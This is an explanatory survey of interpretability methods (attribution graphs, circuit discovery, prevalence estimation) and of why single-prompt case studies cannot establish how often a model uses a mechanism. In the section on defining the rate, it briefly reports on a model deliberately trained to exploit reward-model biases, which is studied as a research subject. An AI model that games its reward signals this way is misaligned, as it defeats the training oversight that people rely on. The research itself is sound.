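# Estimating how often a language model uses a mechanism: from single-prompt case studies to rates over many prompts

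## What one traced prompt shows, and what a rate requires

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a neural network computes between its input and its output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as reverse engineering in three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do, and test those hypotheses. Some of the best-known work on language models applies these steps to a single prompt. A researcher picks a short text, records what the model computes while continuing it, and reconstructs the causes of the next word. Such a trace can show that a particular causal process, called a *mechanism*, helped produce an output at least once, but not how often the model uses that mechanism across the prompts people give it.

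### Components, features and circuits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it converts into a probability. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. The model keeps a running vector for each token position, and each layer adds its output to that vector. Attention layers move information from one position to another, while the other layers, called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, use neurons to process information within a position. Neurons, attention heads and whole layers are all *components* of the model, and the numbers they compute on a given input are their activations.

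Components are awkward units of explanation because one neuron or attention head often does several unrelated jobs. A common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they cannot give each concept its own neuron. Researchers therefore train an auxiliary network to re-express the activations as *features*, each of which tends to respond to one concept, such as Texas. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses an auxiliary network called a transcoder. It takes the input h of an MLP and computes a long list of feature activations, z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), where f is a simple nonlinear function and nearly all the activations are zero. It then predicts the MLP's output as W_dec z + b_dec. Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the tokens it makes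 more likely.

Features are convenient, but other units can also work. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues repeated a case study from the feature literature using the model's raw neurons and got analogous results.

A *circuit* is a subgraph of components or features, with the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour. *Activation patching* can test whether a part belongs to a circuit. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy an activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the other asks the same question about Oakland. If copying one activation from the Oakland run makes the model answer the Dallas question with California's capital, that activation carries the information that distinguishes the two prompts.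 Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, say that such paired prompts give strong causal control, but that suitable pairs are hard to construct for real-world failures.

### How to build an attribution graph

An *attribution graph* maps the direct effects inside the model on one prompt, without requiring a second prompt or a prior hypothesis. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each take input at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Their largest transcoder for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*, which only roughly approximates the original. On a smaller 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the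 same next token as the original on half of the test prompts.

To close the gap, they tailor the replacement to the prompt under study. They add error nodes, which stand for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, and they freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at the values from the original run. This *local replacement model* reproduces the original output exactly on that one prompt. Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so that the edge from a source s to a target t has a simple value:

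A(s → t) = a(s) × w(s → t)

Here a(s) is the activation of the source s, and w(s → t) is the weight from the source to the target t. If a Texas feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", the edge has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edges.

The finished graph has nodes for tokens, active features, errors and output logits, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph by keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. The pruned graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains a fifth less of the model's behaviour. They then manually group features that play the same role on this prompt into *supernodes*.

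This construction has two limitations that affect any later counting. The graph describes the local replacement model, and the original model might reach the same output through a different mechanism. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show what information moved between positions but not why it moved.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) introduces the method with a short example, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds "Austin" to the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. It could also have memorised a similar sentence in training and answered without the Texas step.

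In the graph, a Dallas supernode feeds a Texas supernode, and a supernode for the word "capital" feeds one that promotes the names of capitals. Both paths lead to a supernode that promotes "Austin". The team tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features lowered the activation of the Texas features, had little effect on the capital-promoting features, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the capital-promoting features made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

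In the most telling experiment, the researchers took the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland and activated them in the Dallas run while suppressing those for Texas. The model then output "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is guaranteed by the method, which clamps activations up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as this one.

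Even here the two-step account is incomplete, because the graph also contains direct positive connections from the Dallas features to "Austin". The shortcut and the two-step route therefore both operate on the same prompt.

### The case for single prompts

Lindsey and colleagues present their case studies as "existence proofs", evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate more widely but do not guarantee it. They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases a sample biased by the limits of their tools.

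They defend this way of working by arguing that forming a hypothesis about a model is harder than testing one, which simple tools can often do. They expect forming hypotheses to get harder still as models improve. Each wrong guess also wastes an experiment, so the effort of guessing and the effort of testing compound each other. With a graph, most of the effort comes at the start. After that, they report, a trained reader can identify the key mechanism in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within an hour or two. They compare the method to a microscope, which biologists value for what it lets them discover. Several of the team's findings surprised them, though they concede that they neither preregistered their hypotheses nor ran a blinded comparison.

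I find no fault in the logic for the claims it covers.

One sound counterexample refutes the claim that models never do something. The Sacramento result is evidence against the view that language models answer two-step questions purely from memorised completions. Similarly, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) records the expectation that Claude does not plan its rhymes ahead, and a traced rhyming couplet is evidence against it. A good case study also yields a hypothesis precise enough to test elsewhere. Hanna and Ameisen turned the idea of planning from that couplet into an explicit causal definition and tested it on many prompts in five Qwen-3 models.

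Failing to find the mechanism is much weaker evidence than finding it, because the model may not have used it or the transcoder may have had no feature for it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that if their methods found no problem in a model, that would be only very modest evidence against the model being dangerous.

A positive case gives almost no information about how often a model uses a mechanism. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) distinguishes, in its checklist for authors, between existence claims and generalisations. An existence claim reports that at least one model behaved in a specific way at one specific time, while attributing a capacity or trait to the model is a generalisation, even when the author leaves it implicit. In their introduction, Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" uses intermediate reasoning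 steps, which is a claim about frequency that a set of hand-picked successes cannot support.

### Defining the rate

Fix a mechanism M and a *prompt distribution* D, meaning a population of prompts together with their relative frequencies. Let u(x) equal 1 if the model uses M on prompt x, and 0 if it does not. The *prevalence* of M is the expected value of u when x comes from D:

prevalence(M, D) = E[u(x)] = Σ D(x) · u(x)

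The sum runs over all prompts in the population. In other words, prevalence is the probability that the model uses M on a prompt drawn at random from D. An *existence claim* requires only that u(x) = 1 for at least one x. A successful trace on one prompt therefore shows only that prevalence is at least that prompt's weight in D, which is close to zero in any realistic population.

The definition requires three choices, and the choice of prompt distribution can greatly change the rate. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One feature representing those biases was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation between a human and an assistant. When the same text appeared without that format, the feature was active on 1 of 100 prompts.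 A population split evenly between the two formats would give a rate of 50.5%, and a population of chat logs would give 100%. These rates measure how often the feature is active, which may differ from how often the model uses it.

The second choice is the criterion for "uses". On the Dallas prompt, the two-step route and the shortcut both push the model towards "Austin". A researcher could say that the model uses the two-step route if it contributes anything, if it contributes more than the shortcut, or if the answer changes without it. Ameisen and colleagues warn against using the last criterion as a general standard, because when several mechanisms act together, one can matter without being necessary.

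Hanna and Ameisen's experiments show how much the count can depend on the criterion. They gave models openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right article depends on a noun the model has not yet written ("an accountant"). Features for the planned noun were about equally numerous whether the correct article was "a" or "an". Setting those features to zero hurt performance on the "an" prompts but had almost no effect on the "a" prompts. Counting every prompt where the features are present would include both groups, while counting only prompts where they causally affect the article would include mainly the "an" prompts.

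The third choice is the *detector*, the procedure used to decide whether the model used the mechanism on each prompt. Nobody observes u(x) directly, so every measured rate is an average of a detector's outputs, and two reasonable detectors can differ on identical data. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and singled out 27 features that seemed to work across languages. Twenty were active on all three prompts, but only ten survived pruning in all three graphs. A detector that checks activity would therefore count twice as many of these features as shared as one that checks membership in the pruned graphs.

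### Anywhere from 20% to 95%

Suppose a team draws 1,000 prompts at random from D and builds an attribution graph for each. Suppose also that 25% of the graphs are readable, close to the share Lindsey and colleagues report, that M appears in 80% of the readable ones, and that the verdict from a readable graph is always correct. The team then knows that M was used on 200 prompts and not used on 50, but it doesn't know whether M was used on any of the other 750.

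If the model uses M on none of those 750, prevalence is 200/1,000, or 20%. If it uses M on all of them, prevalence is (200 + 750)/1,000, or 95%. With q for the unknown rate among unreadable prompts, the general form is:

prevalence = 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × q = 0.20 + 0.75q

The range is 75 percentage points wide because 75% of the prompts are unreadable. Tracing a hundred times as many prompts would not narrow it.

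Only information or an assumption about q can narrow the range. If readability is unrelated to whether the model uses M, then q is also 80%, and so is the prevalence. A weaker assumption, that M is no more common among unreadable prompts than readable ones, gives a range of 20% to 80%. The team could also run a different detector on a random sample of the unreadable prompts. If that detector were accurate and found M in 40% of them, the estimate would be 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 50%.

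Prompts with readable graphs are probably not a random sample of all prompts. Ameisen and colleagues describe two situations in which their graphs fail. One is any prompt where the interesting computation is in the attention patterns, as when the model picks the right option in a multiple-choice question. The other is unusual text, such as a request for malware disguised with scrambled capitals, where error nodes fill most of the graph. A mechanism that depends on attention could therefore be common in the model but rare among readable graphs.

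Tan and colleagues used such a filter in a study of why models fail on standard benchmarks, which compared the wrong token with a better alternative. They kept a failure only if substituting the alternative put the model back on a correct path and the model had preferred the wrong token by a clear margin. On GAIA2, a benchmark of long tasks for AI agents, 51 of 300 failures (17%) passed. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, 40.7% of 91 did. A pattern found in all 51 GAIA2 cases could still occur in anywhere from 17% to 100% of the 300 failures. The filter suits the team's purpose of making clean comparisons, but it removes failures that no single token can repair, and those may well have different causes.

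A researcher can always narrow the claim and report 80% "among prompts with readable graphs". That figure is correct, but it applies to a different distribution of prompts, selected by whether the tool produces a readable graph.

### Five ways to get a rate

Researchers can move from single traces towards a rate in five main ways. They can average attribution scores, which estimate how much each part of the model contributed to the output, over a dataset and extract one circuit for the whole task. They can also trace a circuit on each prompt and group the traces, count the prompts on which a feature is active, or combine attribution graphs from many prompts. Finally, they can intervene on every prompt and count how often the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

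These approaches differ in how close they come to measuring u(x). An average over a dataset doesn't give a result for any individual prompt. Counting active features does, but it only measures whether the features are active. Combined graphs vary in how close they come. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) recover the intermediate state or country on 97 of 100 capitals prompts. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) merges graphs across a model's responses, but describes the result as descriptive and doesn't claim to identify causal mechanisms. Interventions come closest to the causal sense of "uses", but they require a hypothesis beforehand and a threshold for what counts as a change.

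Researchers disagree about when two prompts involve the same mechanism. *The Circuit Analysis Research Landscape* (2025), by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and others, describes attribution graphs as "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Counting how often a model uses a mechanism therefore requires a rule for deciding when two traces show the same one. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces how models encode concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. It finds that the graphs differ at the periphery but share a core of features, which appear 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. Requiring whole graphs to match would split those prompts among many mechanisms, while comparing only the core might yield one.

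## Averaging a dataset into one circuit per task

To find a circuit for a task instead of a single prompt, researchers collect hundreds of sentences that require the same skill, such as making a verb agree with its subject. They estimate how much each connection inside the model contributes on each sentence, average those estimates over the dataset, and keep the strongest connections as the circuit.

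Averaging makes sense if the model performs the task in only one way. Prompts would then differ only in incidental details, such as which nouns appear, and averaging would cancel out those differences. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) puts this in statistical terms. An edge e (a connection between two components) has a score s(e, x) on prompt x, and researchers want its expected value over a population of prompts, μ(e) = E[s(e, x)]. The dataset average is a standard estimate of μ(e) and gets more precise as the dataset grows.

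Researchers knew early on that a loosely defined task could involve several circuits. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues say in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that most studies choose a clearly defined behaviour partly because a vague one would give a mix of circuits that is harder to interpret.

### From prompt pairs to edge scores

Researchers usually start with a set of prompt pairs. In the indirect object identification task, the clean prompt might mention that Mary and John went to a shop and end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. A metric m, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", measures how well the model does the task. An edge matters if patching in its corrupted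 activation changes m.

Conmy and colleagues automated this test in an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts with the full graph of attention heads and MLPs and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it substitutes the corrupted activation and measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, using KL divergence (a distance between probability distributions) averaged over all prompts. If removing the edge raises that average by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. On the Greater-Than task, where the model completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

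ACDC needs a new run of the model for every edge it tests, which becomes expensive in large models. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the separate runs with a gradient estimate called edge attribution patching, or EAP:

score(e) = (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation carried by the edge, and the gradient ∂m/∂a comes from the clean run. Scoring all edges for a prompt pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Syed and colleagues average each edge's scores over the pairs, rank the edges by the absolute value of the average, and keep the top k. EAP recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though it approximates patching poorly. In a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching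 effects.

One cause of error is a flat gradient. Suppose an activation a affects the output through min(a, 1), and that a is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting it lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient at a = 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) fix this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the corrupted and clean inputs, a technique called integrated gradients. In the example, the gradient is 1 on half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the other half, so its average is 0.5 and the score is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which equals the actual change in output. Their method, EAP-IG, usually needs only about five blends.

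### Selecting edges and testing the circuit

After averaging the scores, researchers choose how many edges the circuit will have and select high-scoring ones. Hanna and colleagues used a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges. They then discarded any component left without an input or an output. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges that recovers at least 85% of the model's performance.

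Recovery here means *faithfulness*. Researchers run the clean prompts but ablate every edge outside the circuit C, usually by giving it its corrupted activation, and compare the result with two reference points:

faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

In this formula, m(G) is the average metric for the full model, and m(∅) is the average when every edge is corrupted. If the full model scores 5, the fully corrupted model scores 1, and the circuit scores 4.4, faithfulness is 3.4/4, or 0.85. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer, and it falls below 0 if the circuit does worse than the fully corrupted model.

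### What researchers use now

These methods date from 2023 and early 2024, and EAP-IG has become the usual choice. It had the best average results in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of interpretability methods, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, recommends it as the default. ACDC and plain EAP are now used mainly for comparison, as in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), which runs four methods on the same 100 prompts per task.

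ACDC can outperform EAP-IG when the circuit has to be small. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC's circuits kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy in the four larger models tested, while EAP-IG circuits with the same number of edges kept 2–15%. This is probably because EAP-IG scores each edge separately, whereas ACDC tests each edge after removing others. Mueller and colleagues point out that the effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many are ablated together.

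Recent work tries to improve both the scores and the selection. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), one team combined the scores of several EAP variants. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) introduces JuntaLearner, which accounts for interactions between components. Across twelve model-task combinations, its circuits matched the full model's behaviour much more closely than those of a rival method, MAttr. However, MAttr reached high faithfulness with smaller circuits. These methods still summarise a dataset in one circuit or one ranking of components.

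### Frequency and strength in one number

An edge's average score mixes how often the edge matters with how much it matters. Suppose edge A adds 0.1 to the metric on every prompt, while edge B adds 1.0 on a tenth of the prompts and nothing on the rest. Both have an average score of 0.1, so they rank equally. If each edge stood for a mechanism, A's would have a prevalence of 100% and B's 10%.

In general:

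average score = (share of prompts where the edge matters) × (average contribution on those prompts)

The left-hand side alone cannot determine both factors on the right, and a larger dataset only makes the estimate of their product more precise. Signed scores can also cancel when averaged. An edge that adds 0.5 on half of the prompts and subtracts 0.5 on the others has an average score of zero, so it would drop out of the circuit even though it matters on every prompt.

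Faithfulness has the same ambiguity. If the full model's effect is equally large on every prompt, a circuit that recovers 90% of the effect on each prompt has a faithfulness of 0.9, and so does a circuit that recovers all of it on 90% of prompts and none on the other 10%.

Researchers already have a score for each prompt before they average, and these scores contain some of the missing information. An edge's coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation of its scores divided by the absolute value of their mean. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the edge has a nonzero score on at least 1/(1 + CV²) of the prompts. Edge A has a CV of 0, so the bound is 100%. Edge B has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a CV of 3, so the bound is 1/10. The bound is exact for these two edges, but it may be well below the true share for an edge whose contribution varies in size. It also counts prompts where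 the edge has only a tiny effect, so it does not show whether the model uses a mechanism in any stronger sense.

### One circuit from two tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what averaging does when a dataset certainly contains more than one mechanism. They mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks: addition, such as "10 + 50 =", and entity binding, in which the model has to remember what belongs where. An entity-binding prompt might put a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then end with "Box D contains the". They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and measured faithfulness on 200 new prompts from each task.

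| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, which is good evidence that the model handles the two tasks differently. But the circuit from the mixed dataset does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit and its two scores could easily conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks.

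The edges suggest otherwise, since the mixed circuit is mostly a union of parts from the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% also appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit has plenty of room for both sets of parts because it contains 5% of Llama's roughly one million edges, or about 50,000.

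These percentages also don't measure the prevalence of either mechanism. Each task supplied half of the prompts, but entity binding has almost four times as many exclusive edges as arithmetic. Faithfulness is also a poor guide to the proportions. When Rai and colleagues varied the mixture in steps of 10 percentage points, faithfulness on both tasks stayed close to that of circuits found on each task alone over most of the range, and fell sharply only when one task was absent or nearly absent. In GPT-2 Small, a task that made up 40% of the prompts already had a circuit as faithful as one found on that task alone.

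The result depends on the scoring method. With plain EAP, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding, so it effectively represented only arithmetic. Still, seven of the nine task pairs tested with EAP showed the mixing effect. Rai and colleagues conclude that mixing can happen without faithfulness revealing it, not that it always happens.

Addition and entity binding are separate tasks, so the experiment shows only that a circuit can be faithful even when two mechanisms are present. But Rai and colleagues also find that circuits often fail to transfer fully between variants of a single task, and they propose grouping similar prompts before averaging.

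### Is the variation noise?

If prompts gave noisy readings of one circuit, a reasonably large dataset should yield nearly the same circuit each time. Méloux and colleagues checked this at each stage of the process. They first computed exact patching effects for every edge on individual prompts, which was computationally feasible only in GPT-2 Small and on two tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, so the effects vary even without approximation. For EAP scores, which approximate these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

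The CV also gives a lower bound on how often an edge has an effect. A CV of 0.5 implies some effect on at least 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%, of the prompts, so on these narrow datasets an edge with that much variation looks more like edge A than edge B. For a CV above 1, the lower bound falls below 50%, and for EAP scores even that bound is unreliable, because part of the spread comes from approximation error.

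The variation carries over to the finished circuits. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets by sampling from the original prompts with replacement and ran the whole procedure on each. They compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two circuits. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72 edges.

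We would expect rare but strong mechanisms to cause some of this instability. With 100 prompts, edge B's average score typically falls between 0.07 and 0.13, while edge A's is always 0.1. If the cutoff for entering the circuit is near 0.1, edge B will appear in some circuits but not others. This variation arises because the model relies on edge B for only some prompts, though someone looking for one circuit per task would treat it as sampling noise.

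The circuit found also depends on the researcher's settings. On the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one change of settings produced a circuit with a Jaccard index of 0.09 against the median circuit, though both made errors on about 20% of prompts. But these circuits had only 10 to 33 edges, so swapping a few changes the index a lot. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting stability under resampling, and tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

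### CEAP and the variation it leaves

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, attribute some of the instability to poor scoring. They distinguish variation between samples of prompts, between phrasings, and between individual prompts. To address the variation between samples, they propose a new scoring method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP).

EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path from the corrupted input to the clean one. CEAP splits the path into K steps and multiplies each gradient by the change that occurs during that step:

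score(e) = Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here g_k is the gradient at step k. The two methods differ when an activation changes at an uneven rate along the path. In an example from Wu and colleagues, an activation changes by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3 over three equal stretches of the path, where the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. Its true effect on the output is 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also its CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the total change, 5/3, by the average gradient, 2/3, and gets 10/9. Another edge in the example has a true effect of 1 and a score of 1 under both methods, so EAP-IG ranks the two edges in the wrong order.

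Wu and colleagues prove that conductance always ranks edges correctly when their effects simply add up, while integrated gradients can rank them wrongly. Effects in real networks don't always add up, so the proof does not guarantee better circuits in practice. In tests on four models, each with four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's did, but they were not consistently more faithful. CEAP therefore gives a steadier estimate of the average effect, which still combines how often an edge has an effect with how strong that effect is.

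Variation between phrasings was harder to remove. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts and found that the circuits clustered by sentence template. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 Small, the templates formed two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. In one case, they applied the circuit from a sentence beginning "The senators like to watch" to one beginning "The teachers the parent". Both sentences call for a plural verb, but the first sentence's circuit made the model favour a singular verb in the second.

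Méloux and colleagues measured something different when they found a fairly high Jaccard index of 0.80 between circuits after paraphrasing the prompts. They compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, and they did not paraphrase the subject–verb prompts. Two datasets with a similar mix of templates can give similar average circuits even if every template has its own circuit, so their result may not conflict with this one.

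Wu and colleagues also tried models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping that these would have to reuse one circuit across templates. On the first of two coding tasks, the average overlap between templates was 0.31 for a sparse model and 0.37 for an ordinary model of similar quality. On the second, it was 0.39 for both. They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endlessly many ways. That may be too pessimistic for estimating a rate, which only has to cover a stated distribution of prompts, not every possible phrasing. But the circuit found still depends partly on the mix of templates in the dataset.

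They consider the variation between individual prompts mostly harmless. A circuit that is faithful on average can have terrible faithfulness on particular prompts, mainly because the formula divides by how much corrupting the prompt changes the full model's metric. If a circuit misses the full model's metric by 0.02, faithfulness is off by 0.04 when corruption changes that metric by 0.5, but by 20 when corruption changes it by only 0.001. Estimating prevalence by counting the prompts on which a circuit is faithful would therefore record many false failures where corruption barely changes the full model's metric.

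Wu and colleagues recommend dividing the circuit's total effect over all prompts by the model's total effect, instead of averaging the ratios for each prompt. This removes the extreme values but gives more weight to prompts with large effects, which makes the result even less like a share of prompts.

### Consensus circuits

Another response to instability is to build the circuit many times and keep the edges that recur. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) prunes the attribution graph for one prompt with several combinations of thresholds, then scores each edge's stability as the fraction of pruned graphs that contain it. Edges in every pruned graph form the core, other edges in at least half of them are contingent, and the rest count as noise.

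If each threshold setting were stricter than the last, the consensus would always equal the strictest version, so Parekh combines strict thresholds for nodes with loose ones for edges, and vice versa. The resulting cores were about 40 times smaller than the union of all versions. He tested them on 20 prompts by copying activations from a prompt with a different answer. Copying them at the core's nodes shifted the output towards that answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 1.6 for nodes of matched influence.

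Parekh's stability score for an edge is the fraction of pruning settings under which the edge survives on a single prompt. A score of 1 means that the edge survived every setting he tried on that prompt. Although prevalence is also a fraction between 0 and 1, the stability score doesn't measure how many other prompts involve the edge.

Resampling the prompts comes closer to measuring prevalence, but it doesn't measure it either. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses resampling to retain edges whose scores are consistently positive. Suppose a dataset has 100 prompts and edge B matters on ten of them. Its average score in a resampled dataset is positive unless the sample misses all ten, which has a probability of 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. Edge B would have a positive score in almost every resample and be retained, even though it matters on only a tenth of the prompts.

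## Tracing a circuit for each prompt and grouping the results

Averaging over a dataset discards information about which edges the model used on each prompt. The alternative is to trace a circuit for every prompt and then group prompts with similar circuits. If 1,000 circuits fall into a group of 700 and a group of 300, and each group corresponds to one mechanism, the group sizes give rates of 70% and 30%. Because the unit of analysis is the prompt rather than the task, researchers no longer have to assume that a task has only one mechanism.

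Tracing circuits for thousands of prompts requires a method that uses little compute per prompt and doesn't need a hand-made corrupted version of each one.

### Information flow routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) introduced an early method for tracing a circuit for each prompt. It needs only one forward pass, and it works on any text because it doesn't require templates. On 50 indirect-object prompts, it took 5 seconds, while ACDC took 8 minutes.

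The method relies on each layer adding its output to a token's running vector. If a vector y is the sum of z_1, ..., z_m, the importance of each part depends on how close it is to the total:

proximity(z_j) = max(‖y‖ − ‖y − z_j‖, 0)

importance(z_j) = proximity(z_j) / Σ_k proximity(z_k)

Here ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. If y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1), then ‖y‖ is 4, the two parts are at distances 1 and 3 from y, and their proximities are 3 and 1. Their importances are therefore 75% and 25%.

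The algorithm starts from the model's final vector at the last token. It keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves down to the vectors at the other end of those edges, and repeats. It splits each attention head's output by source token, so the graph shows which earlier positions supplied the information. Any part whose distance from y is greater than the length of y gets an importance of zero, so the graph tends to leave out heads that mainly cancel what other components have written, even though these heads can affect the answer.

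Ferrando and Voita count a head as active on a prediction if at least one of its edges is in the graph. A head's activation frequency is the share of predictions on which it is active. This resembles prevalence but describes a single head. On indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 Small, the heads from the published circuit had high frequencies, but several other heads were active almost every time. These other heads were just as active on corrupted prompts with three different names. They performed general functions that the model needs for both kinds of prompt.

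Ferrando and Voita ran Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences from C4, a collection of web pages, and found that heads were active more often in the lower layers than in the upper ones. Nearly all the heads that take most of their information from the preceding token were by far the most important heads in their layers. Other heads in the lower layers combine the fragments of a word that the tokenizer has split. These heads matter almost only on the later fragments, so how often they are active in a corpus depends partly on how often the tokenizer splits words.

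Which heads mattered most depended heavily on the text. The most important heads for addition problems were among the least important on web text, and code and non-English text each had their own specialised heads. Addition and subtraction shared most of their important heads, but a few heads were active for only one of them. A frequency measured on web pages would therefore be a very poor guide to how often the model uses its addition heads on arithmetic.

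Ferrando and Voita also looked for groups by describing each prediction by the importance of every head and MLP, then projecting these descriptions onto a two-dimensional map. Predictions made at function words, such as prepositions, clustered by part of speech, while those made at content words mostly formed one large cloud. One small, separate cluster consisted almost entirely of the first full stop in a text (823 of 826 points), where most layers contributed almost nothing. The map shows that some kinds of token have characteristic routes, but there is no obvious way to use it to divide the large cloud into mechanisms and count them.

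### ACC++ and the causes of attention

Information flow routes, like attribution graphs, treat attention weights as given. If the same head copies the same name on two prompts, the two graphs can look identical even if the head attended to the name for different reasons. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces those reasons with a method called ACC++.

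At each position, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the current and earlier tokens, then copies information from them in proportion. The weight on a source token s from a destination token d depends on a score:

score(d, s) = x_dᵀ Ω x_s

Here x_d and x_s are the vectors at the two positions, and Ω is a fixed matrix for the head. Singular value decomposition separates Ω into independent channels (64 per head in GPT-2 Small). Each vector is a sum of what earlier components wrote, so the score is also a sum, with one term for each component on each channel. Franco and colleagues call what one component writes on one channel a candidate *signal*.

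ACC++ uses integrated gradients to rank the candidates by their effect on the attention weight. It removes the top candidate, recalculates the weight, and repeats this until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that made the head attend to that token. ACC++ runs this search separately for signals at the destination and at the sources.

The threshold is 2.5/d, where d is the number of tokens the head can attend to. With 20 tokens, an even split would give each one a weight of 0.05, so the threshold is 0.125. If a head places a weight of 0.6 on "Mary", ACC++ removes signals until that weight drops below 0.125. Franco and colleagues describe 2.5 as a heuristic, which they chose because the distribution of attention weights bends at about 2.5 times an even share.

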